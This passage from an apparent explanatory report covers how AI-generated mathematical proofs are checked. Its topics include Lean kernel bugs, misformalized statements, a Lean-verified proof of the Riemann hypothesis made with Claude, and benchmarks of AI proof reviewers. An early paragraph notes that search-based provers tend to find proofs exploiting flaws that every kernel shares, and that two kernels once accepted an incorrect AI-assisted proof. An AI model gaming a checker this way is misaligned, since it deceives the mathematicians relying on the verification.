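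So the argument about independent kernels is strong for accidental mistakes but weaker for proofs found by search. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. If their failures are unrelated, a bad proof written by accident gets past both about once in a trillion. But a system that tries many proofs and keeps the ones that pass selects for the bad proofs that both kernels accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

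The number of kernels can also be misleading, because a second checker is less useful if it shares the first one's design. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one. It was fast enough to check all of Mathlib, running 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. But it had the same bug as the official kernel, because its code for handling these definitions was translated from the official code.

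Lean now comes with two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, that have been formally proved correct. They give much better protection than another unproved program would. According to Lean FRO, users must still assume that Lean's logic is free of contradictions, that comparator's sandbox and exporting code work correctly, and that no bug affects every kernel they use.

They also rely on the trusted statement meaning what people think it means. No kernel can check that.

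### When the formal statement says something else

A formal statement that does not say what the intended theorem says is a misformalization. One of the easiest ways to write one in Lean is to subtract natural numbers. Natural numbers cannot be negative, and Lean's subtraction has to give some natural number as its answer, so 3 − 5 is 0. Consider this theorem:

```
theorem small_square (n : Nat) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n * n < 25 :=
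  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The author meant to say that if n − 5 is negative, then n² is less than 25. This is true, since n must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. But in Lean, n − 5 is a natural number, so it can't be negative. No value of n satisfies the hypothesis `h`, so the theorem doesn't apply to any number.

Anyone who can read the proof can see this, because it does no arithmetic with n or 25. It derives a contradiction from `h` and the library theorem that no natural number is less than 0, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean would accept the same proof if the conclusion were changed to 1 = 2. The file has no `sorry` and no added axioms, and every kernel would be right to accept it.

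A reader who does not know Lean's rule for subtraction can still find the problem by trying a value the theorem is supposed to cover. For n = 3, the hypothesis becomes 0 < 0, which is false. A good habit is to ask for at least one example that meets all the hypotheses and have Lean confirm it.

The repair is also easy to get wrong. Changing n to an integer makes subtraction work as usual, but it allows n to be −10. Then n − 5 is negative and n² is 100, so the theorem is false. Keeping n natural and writing the hypothesis as `n < 5` matches what the author meant.

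Misformalization can make a hard statement trivial, and it can also make a true statement false. For ordinary numbers, (a − b) + b is always a. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 rather than 3. A false version of a known theorem does little harm, since nobody will manage to prove it. A false version of an open conjecture is more dangerous, because an AI system may refute it and appear to have settled the conjecture.

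Readers also can't rely on a statement's name or notation to tell what has been proved. An author can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to any statement, or change the meaning of standard symbols so that a trivial claim looks like Fermat's last theorem. Comparator detects altered notation if the trusted file is correct. Even a perfect translation keeps any fault in the original question, such as the loose wording of Erdős Problem 728.

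*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that, with a formal proof, people have to verify only that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. This greatly reduces the work for Fermat's last theorem, because the statement takes one line and the proof takes hundreds of pages. It reduces the work less when the statement depends on definitions that take pages to write and that few people know well.

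After a computer has checked a proof, people must still check that the formal statement matches the claim. One example is OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It says that a flow driven by a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that writing and checking the Lean proof took 17 hours. When they wrote, later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to check that the Lean statement matched the claim. This mattered because the famous Navier–Stokes problem has several versions, and most people who mention it mean one without an outside force, which this result does not address.

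### How often formal statements are wrong

The best measurement comes from statements that experts wrote carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalizing the statements, but not the proofs, of the main results from 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020. They then reviewed each statement by hand for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper.

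After this review, they had AI models audit every file three times, twice with Claude Fable 5 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked the models to look for subtle errors in the statements and the underlying definitions, and suggested testing special cases and searching for a short proof or disproof of the theorem. A result from a top journal that turns out to have a five-line proof has probably been misformalized. People examined everything the models reported.

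| Outcome of the audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| A mistake in the formalization | 11 |
| A missing assumption in the published theorem | 7 |

Human review had therefore left mistakes in 22% of the statements. The true figure could be higher, because the audits may have missed some. The team had also started with the easiest cases, rating 207 papers from 1 to 5 for how hard their main statements would be to formalize and taking 47 of the 50 from the two easiest levels. But Browning and colleagues do not say how serious the 11 mistakes were. They fixed them all before releasing the collection, and nobody has reported another since.

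The seven faults in published papers were small. In one theorem, a positive probability is at most the product of a constant, log ℓ and other factors, where ℓ is a whole number. The paper does not exclude ℓ = 1, but log 1 is 0, and a positive probability cannot be at most 0. A human reader assumes without thinking that ℓ is at least 2. In Lean, the theorem is false until someone adds that condition, and that person has to decide what the authors meant. When this was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the authors.

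Conventions caused similar trouble. A "solution" of a differential equation may have to be smooth, or may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker, averaged sense. Specialists know from context which meaning applies, and the paper may never state it. A formal statement has to use one specific meaning, and an AI system may choose the wrong one, as Aletheia did with many of the Erdős problems.

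By October 2, outside groups had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are true as written. Some could still be weaker than the results they were meant to express, which would have made them easier to prove.

Open conjectures are harder to formalize correctly because there is no known proof to test the statement against. FormalConjectures, a collection that Google DeepMind started, contained 3,604 formal statements by October 2, 2026, mostly of open problems. Its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, about one for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors could be lower, because a single statement may need several fixes, or higher, because the count leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Still, the number of fixes is a reason to doubt a new statement in such a collection until people have used it for a while.

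Large formalizations made by AI vary widely in quality, so people still have to check each one. In May 2026, Meta published what it described as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but according to Quanta Magazine they were "riddled with errors". Experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's last theorem a few months later, and with several by the startup Axiom Math in the fall.

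Formalization also reveals errors in papers written by people. In a project on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All the errors were minor and correctable.

Many results still take a great deal of preparation to state formally, because Mathlib lacks basic definitions in symplectic geometry, Lie theory and several other fields. Browning and colleagues formalized none of the 74 papers at their two hardest levels. Anyone who formalizes a proof in these fields must also write the missing definitions, and reviewers must check them without the help of a community that has used them for years.

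### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this came in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ. For suitable values of s, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. This implies a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are below any given number.

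On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The equivalent text would fill more than 250,000 pages, so referees could not check it in the ordinary way.

The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports work on the library, endorsed the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his own checks.

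On November 12, eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published a list of questions to ask about any "verified in Lean" claim. According to Xataka's summary, readers should ask whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

There was unusually little risk that the formal statement misstated the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described 16 months earlier in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In that version, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

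Anyone who knows the mathematics can check this in a few minutes. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. If the list had started at −4 by mistake, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero of ζ and its real part is not 1/2. ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) an artificial value. The condition that s is not 1 keeps that value out of the hypothesis.

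A reviewer also needs to know that Mathlib's ζ is the real zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll had used the same definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof. Other people had written and published the statement long before, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their argument.

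Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the library proved this statement, not a weaker one, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The library depended directly only on Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, so the result did not depend on one person's computer.

Sutherland's log covered the remaining questions. The results below come from Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, except those for the rebuild and the kernel runs still going on November 22, which come from ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

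| Check | State on November 22 |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Rebuild on an isolated computer | Proof file identical in all 61.5 billion bytes |
| Nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted |
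| Official kernel on the exported proof | Still running, but it had accepted each file separately |

Lean4lean at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. In a log that recorded only "pass" or "fail", the first result would have looked the same as finding a wrong step. Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test can expose a misformalization, because a statement with an accidental loophole is unlikely to lead to the right consequences.

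The communities ran their checkers on an exported file that contained definitions and proof terms but no programs. Compiling 17 million lines of someone else's code means running any programs it contains, and nobody could read them all first. A kernel only reads the exported file, which avoids that risk. One of the kernels that accepted the proof, con-ron, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, as does con-leche. This guarantee mattered more than usual because in July two kernels had accepted the same incorrect AI-assisted proof.

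In a separate check, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled the library, examined the axioms and ran nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 declarations (individual definitions and theorems), according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

The Riemann hypothesis could still be unproved only if the proof depended on a flaw shared by every one of these kernels, Lean's logic contained a contradiction, or Mathlib's definition was wrong in a way that specialists had missed. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was about zero. The hypothesis is proved, and the library also proves the generalized version for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that this does not automatically extend to broader classes of functions.

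Certifying the proof took about a day, even though it was far longer than the one Hales's referees spent four years on. It went that quickly because the statement was short and already in Mathlib. For a proof of the same length in a field that Mathlib doesn't cover, reviewers would have had to check many pages of new definitions before a kernel check meant much.

### Certifying a proof and understanding it

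Daniel Litt wrote that the formal proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. That included Alpöge, who wrote in his note that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He had chosen the direction of the work, but some of the techniques were outside his field.

Mathematicians have previously certified proofs without fully understanding them. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he had small doubts about it. Johan Commelin's team formalized and simplified the proof with only minor corrections. According to slides by the Lean FRO (2026), they did this without fully understanding the proof, using Lean as a guide. However, Scholze and Clausen had written their original argument for other mathematicians to read, while the proof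 of the Riemann hypothesis began as a text for a computer.

Alpöge's note gives specialists some idea of the strategy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method. That method settles the analogous problem for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It relies on counting how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude suggested getting the same effect from a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument greatly before long.

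Only one of the files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, so the code itself gave little help. A group of volunteers mapped how the files depended on one another and found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the library. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib had never covered. A specialist who trusts those theories can therefore start with the 6.6%. But when the volunteers removed everything that the main theorems did not use, the library shrank by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

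Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. They expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Several kernels accepted the result, which would fill fewer than 1,300 pages at the original ratio of lines to pages. The team also released a longer version with explanations for human readers. By then no mathematician had read the whole proof, and no paper accompanied it.

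The rewrite adds a little evidence that the hypothesis is true because parts of the argument are different, although the same company and model produced both versions. It is useful mainly because people can now realistically study the proof. Rubinstein has also circulated a draft that explains the mathematical methods.

Mathematicians still need to understand a computer-checked proof, even though they can believe the theorem without understanding it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, observed that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that somebody has to find the essential ideas in the code. Until someone does, other mathematicians can't reuse those ideas or judge who deserves credit for them. A Lean file has to prove every lemma or take it from the library, but it doesn't have to include sources for its ideas, so a proof can pass every kernel's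 check and still have the attribution problems that First Proof's referees complained about.

Official recognition is a separate process. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and on November 22 its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. According to unwire.hk, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A note and a code archive on the author's own website are unlikely to start the two-year wait. The rules date from a time when the main worry about a claimed proof was that it might contain a mistake, and waiting gave readers time to find one. Readers of this proof would mostly use the wait to learn what it says.

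## AI reviewers compared with expert verdicts

Specialists cannot read every AI proof, and many of them have no Lean version. An AI reviewer, meaning a language model or harness that judges proofs, costs far less than a specialist. Researchers have tested how well these reviewers agree with experts, mostly on olympiad proofs but also on research papers and First Proof's solutions.

In some tests the reviewer only has to pass or fail a proof, while in others it has to locate the error and explain it, which is harder. A reviewer can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, by objecting to a correct line and missing the false one. This counts as a success if only the verdict is scored, but the objection doesn't help anyone repair the proof.

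### Precision, recall and kappa

Experts marked the 435 proofs in ProofBench from 0 to 7. If 6 is the pass mark, 94 proofs passed. A reviewer that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts about the other 341, or 78.4% of the time. When most of the proofs are bad, a high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can tell good proofs from bad ones.

Two other measures, precision and recall, capture different kinds of reviewer error. Precision is the share of the proofs the reviewer passes that experts also passed. Recall is the share of the proofs experts passed that the reviewer also passes. A reviewer that fails every proof has a recall of 0 and an undefined precision, because it passes nothing.

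When reviewers are tested on locating errors rather than judging whole proofs, precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. Some papers use "false negative" for a flawed proof that the reviewer accepts, while others use it for a valid proof that the reviewer rejects.

Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

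kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the reviewer passed the same number of proofs but chose them at random. For the reviewer that fails every proof, observed and chance agreement are both 78.4%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Grayzel had three inexpensive open-weight models judge the ProofBench proofs and combined their verdicts in two ways. The numbers of proofs in this table follow from the published precision and recall:

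| Rule | Proofs passed | Also passed by experts | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail everything | 0 | 0 | 78.4% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Pass if all three models pass | 62 | 55 | 89.4% | 0.887 | 0.585 | 0.644 |
| Pass if at least two models pass | 98 | 77 | 91.3% | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.746 |

Under the majority rule, the models passed 22.5% of the proofs and the experts passed 21.6%. Random choices at these rates would agree on a pass 4.9% of the time and on a fail 60.7% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.6%. Kappa is then (0.913 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or about 0.75.

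The unanimous rule accepted only 7 proofs that experts had failed, but it rejected 39 of the 94 good ones. The majority rule accepted 21 bad proofs and rejected 17 good ones. Someone with little time to read proofs might prefer the unanimous rule, while someone hoping for a rare solution to an open problem would probably accept more bad proofs to avoid missing it.

Precision also depends on what share of the proofs are valid. The majority rule passed about 6% of the proofs that experts had failed. Suppose it had the same error rates on 10,000 attempts at hard problems, of which only 100 were valid. It would pass about 82 valid proofs and 610 invalid ones, so its precision would fall from 0.786 to about 0.12. This is one reason a reviewer can do well on a benchmark and still pass mostly bad proofs of open problems, as the AI verifier in the Gemini study of Erdős problems did.

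### Do good reviewers have to be expensive?

Grayzel's main test used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and compared cheap models with two leading ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreed with the experts' pass or fail decisions on 87.5% of the proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are too small to rank the models. Judging all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

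On ProofBench, the three cheap models individually had kappas between 0.609 and 0.730. In the Open Proof Corpus, two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both labeled. If they passed 43% of those proofs, as judges did in the whole collection, their kappa would be about 0.80. ProofBench and the Open Proof Corpus use different problems, so this is only a rough guide to how much the models could improve.

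None of the three cheap models was reliably the best. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest kappa on the full IMO-GradingBench and the highest on ProofBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the opposite. A mathematician who chose a reviewer by its score on one benchmark could easily end up with the worst one for another.

Some disagreements with the experts came from the marking scale. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to round a proof worth 4 or 5 either down to a clear fail or up to a pass. When all three models passed a proof in IMO-GradingBench that experts had failed, the experts had usually given it 4 or 5. GPT-5.5 judged 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and agreed with the experts on 22 and with the three models on 18. Its verdict often depended on a specific question that human markers also disagree about, such as whether a proof could cite a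 classical theorem without proving it.

The models in this study also had a correct solution to compare with each proof. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models without a correct solution, again on olympiad-level problems. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of valid proofs that a reviewer accepts and the share of invalid proofs that it rejects, so a reviewer that rejects every proof scores 50%.

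The average scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They also gave different verdicts more often when asked about the same proof three times. Grayzel suggests that cheap models matched the leading ones in the earlier test because the reference solution made the proofs easier to check. If that is right, a small model is a riskier choice for an open problem, where no reference solution exists.

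The AI reviewer's instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. One prompt demanding strict step-by-step marking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it made the model reject many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which a small model accepted a flawed proof. It either repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled in the missing argument itself and did not report the gap. Human referees can also make the second mistake when they give an author the benefit of the doubt. One of the new prompts made use of this habit by having the model repair the proof and then mark the original as incorrect if the repair was not trivial.

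With Claude Code's help, the team found 12 prompts that together led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the error in 137 of 140 invalid proofs. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of the errors, and the team checked a sample of 15. With the strictest prompt alone, GPT-OSS-120B identified only 108 errors. However, some of the prompts made the model reject more than a third of the correct proofs, so a reviewer that failed every proof the model rejected under any prompt would be of little use.

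The team therefore searched for a more balanced set of prompts. The resulting reviewer calls a model 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the leading models' scores. A small model with carefully chosen prompts can therefore replace a large one for checking olympiad proofs. Neither study tested this on research proofs, where a reviewer may need to know specialized literature.

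### Pseudo-formalization

A reviewer that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of exactly what each earlier result says. Lean avoids this difficulty by making every part of a proof state its assumptions and conclusion. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, do something similar in ordinary language. A language model carries out all the steps:

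1. It rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof, and makes clear which other modules it uses. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
2. It checks each module separately. It sees what the other modules assume and conclude, and takes them as correct for the moment.
3. It collects the objections and decides which ones matter. The user chooses how strict it should be, since a harmless ambiguity may be worth fixing before publication but does not make a proof invalid.
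4. It repeats the procedure several times and rejects the proof if any of the runs does.

One of the paper's examples is an AI solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result in the solution is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} has elements of both signs but does not contain both d and −d for any d. A reader twenty lines further on could easily misremember the first claim as the second. When the model checked the lemma in the rewritten proof, it was given the exact statement of the early result, and it found the mistake.

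Rewriting the proof can also introduce or hide mistakes. If the model fills a gap while rewriting, the later review steps will check a better proof than the author's. Comparing the two versions reduces this risk, but a model that overlooks the gap once may overlook it again.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 100 mathematical preprints whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. With GPT-5.4 mini, it found more of these errors than the same model did by reading the papers in the ordinary way. But both approaches missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors after eight runs, and both reported several others per paper. Some of those may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the test cannot show how many were false alarms.

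### The test on First Proof's solutions

Referees explain what is wrong with a proof as well as where, so their reports are a better standard for comparison. Barkallah and colleagues, who include Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team, built a second test from the June round's 39 solutions. On the advice of First Proof's organizers, they left out the solutions from one of the four systems because these contained so many errors. They then kept a solution only if all its referees had called it essentially flawless or all had found it needed at least major revisions. This left 16 proofs, of which they counted 13 as flawed and 3 as correct.

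First Proof had passed 17 solutions in June, so 3 correct proofs looks low. The difference comes from leaving out solutions that passed with minor revisions. Referees often disagreed about whether these contained a mathematical error, so excluding them makes the labels "flawed" and "correct" more reliable. The 13 flawed proofs match the combined number of failures for ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the system left out must be Momus.

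The selection also makes the test easier in one respect, because a reviewer never has to decide whether a brief step in a sound proof is a harmless omission, the question on which the human referees disagreed most. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often the reviewer would reject a valid one.

GPT-5.5 read the referee reports and combined them into a list of 24 errors, each with a quotation from the proof and a description of the fault. The same model then reviewed the proofs, with instructions to check first that each proof addressed the right problem, and then to check definitions, look up cited results and search for counterexamples. It could search the web, but not GitHub or First Proof's website, where it might have found the referee reports.

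| Method, one run | Share of the 24 errors found (recall) | Share of reports that matched one (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The difference in recall is about three errors. Repeating the checks raised the recall of pseudo-formalization to 0.71, or about 17 errors, but hardly changed the result for ordinary reading. The extra runs of ordinary reading seem to have found mostly the same errors.

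Even the better method missed more than a quarter of the errors that referees had found in two days. The figures are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 extracted the list of errors from the referees' objections and then judged whether its own reports matched it, so misreading an objection could affect both steps. The test also counts any report that matches nothing on the list as a false alarm, although the referees may have missed some errors.

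### OSVerify

Pseudo-formalization makes the parts of a proof easier to check. OSVerify, which a team based at Stanford describes in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, instead divides the reviewer's work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces. The validator looks at one proposed error at a time with the full proof in view. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgment several times. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator classifies any one error as substantial often enough.

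Researchers tested the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one, using GPT-OSS-120B on First Proof's problems. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

A "one-sided" system should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting hardly any valid ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a test on 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones. Asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof, and rejecting the proof if enough were negative, caught 35.9%. Extra training of the validator raised OSVerify's figure to 62.3%.

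Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proofs are valid and that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 of the valid ones. With repeated verdicts, experts would have to read 672 proofs to find the other 95, or about seven for each valid proof. With OSVerify, they would read 473, or about five for each valid proof, so most of the proofs they read would still be invalid.

These figures are also best-case, because the team chose the cutoff for rejection using the same solutions on which it measured performance. With only 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows the reviewer to reject only one, so a single unusual proof can change the result. But the team deliberately used weak models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

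### Errors in OpenAI's preprints and the Manin constant paper

OSVerify's most striking results come from research papers, and its developers are the source for all of them. One of the developers, Shurui Liu, wrote the *Notes* and co-wrote the Manin constant paper discussed below.

OSVerify, running on a leading model, reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. The developers report that experts confirmed the mistakes, that OpenAI's internal models had missed them, and that the papers' main conclusions remained valid after revision.

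This does not contradict the human audit of OpenAI's ten August results, which found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result. The two sets of papers appear to be separate. Liu cites the 11 preprints to OpenAI's much larger release of October 6 and names four topics: the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, unit distances in the plane, the trilinear Hilbert transform and quantum geometric Langlands. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists none of these among the ten August results, and mentions unit distances only as the subject of an earlier result, from May. The other seven preprints could still overlap with the August results. Even so, a paper can contain a nontrivial mistake while its principal result is correct, as the developers found in October's preprints.

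In the other case, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) asked AI systems to check their proof before they released it. *On The Manin Constant* proves a conjecture about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Each curve of a certain kind has a number, the Manin constant, which compares two natural ways of measuring the curve. The conjecture is that this number is always 1 or −1. Earlier work had shown that it is a whole number. The new proof shows that it divides 2, then rules out 2 and −2 with a separate argument.

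Liu writes that 12 rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. Human reviewers had also missed it, according to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Since an older model found an error that newer ones missed, the way OSVerify organizes the search probably helped. But developers have more reason to report a case like this than one where another reviewer found an error their system missed.

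Liu also describes a proof by Q. Tang that two constructions from representation theory produce the same basis. GPT-6 Pro drafted it and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. A repair can introduce new mistakes or leave old ones, so a repaired proof needs a full review, not just a check of the changed lines.

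### Euclid's propositions and FrontierMath

Euclid's *Elements*, written around 300 BC, contains 465 propositions in a fixed order. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove each one using only Euclid's definitions and assumptions and the propositions before it. They mainly wanted to compare the style of AI and human proofs, but they also needed to know which proofs were wrong.

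Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times and wrote 1,395 proofs. An AI judge flagged errors in 29 of them. Two human experts examined the flagged proofs and confirmed errors in 26, a precision of about 90%. This precision is impressive because errors were rare. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of the correct proofs, it would have raised about 14 false alarms instead of three.

The study does not report recall because the experts read only a sample of the proofs that the judge had accepted, taken from those that took a different route from the standard proof. Some evidence suggests that a single check was not enough. The judge at first classified 11 of the 29 flagged proofs as valid alternatives, and a separate audit flagged them later by looking for contradictions in the geometry, such as points in impossible positions.

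Li and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all the propositions, and report that neither made any errors. But the table of results gives their figures only after the AI check, without the expert validation that followed for Claude Opus 4.6. The zeros mean that the AI judge found no errors, which is weaker evidence than an expert reading. The newer models may well have made none, since the propositions are ancient and well known.

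AI reviewers can also find mistakes in work that experts prepared. Epoch AI used them to look for faults in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult problems with definite answers. Their flags led people to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. The reviewers checked problems and answers, not complete proofs. The result shows that AI reviewers can be worth using on material that specialists have written and already trust, but measuring their precision would also require the number of flags that people dismissed, and measuring their recall would require the number of faults that no model noticed.

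### Acting on an AI review

When an AI reviewer reports an error, it identifies a step and gives a reason the step fails, so a specialist can often confirm or dismiss the objection without reading the rest of the proof. The objection may be wrong. For example, a correct lemma in one of OpenAI's August papers looked false because a bar was missing from the extracted text. Even then, the specialist usually only has to spend time looking at one passage.

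When an AI reviewer reports no errors, there is no particular step to check. Suppose half the proofs in a collection are flawed, and a reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones and never objects to a valid one. If it finds no errors in a proof, the probability that the proof is valid rises from 50% to 77%. If a second, independent reviewer of the same quality also finds none, the probability rises to 92%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 77%.

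Grayzel's figures show that different models miss many of the same errors. Experts failed 659 of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 63 of these, GPT-OSS-120B passed 120, and Gemma-4-31B passed 183. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed the same flawed proof only about 3 times. They did so 45 times. In 32 of those cases, the experts had given the proof 4 or 5 points, which was nearly a pass, and the models could not give an equivalent mark. The other 13 are still four times as many as expected by chance.

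In a more extreme example, all 12 checks of the Manin constant draft missed the error. If each check had an independent 50% chance of finding it, this would happen only about once in 4,000 times. Either the error was very hard to find, or the checks had similar weaknesses.

Varying the checks therefore makes more sense than repeating the same one. It may help to use a second model or to set a different task, such as repairing the proof, looking up its citations or searching for a counterexample to each lemma. The varied prompts in Naik and colleagues' study found errors that the strictest single prompt missed, and the audit of Euclid's geometry found errors that the general judge had accepted.

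*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author developed with GPT-5.6 Sol in about four days. The author tested proposed lemmas for counterexamples and removed some false ones. Two outside audits with AI assistance followed. The author treats agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking, calls the paper a preliminary report because these audits do not replace a human one, and asks readers to report any errors.

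## The cost of expert review, and the rules for publishing AI proofs

Checking a proof can now cost far more than generating it. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra wrote ten solutions for $36, or $3.60 each. Thirty specialists then met for two days to judge the 45 solutions that the five systems had submitted. If they worked full days, each solution took an average of about 1.3 days of a specialist's time.

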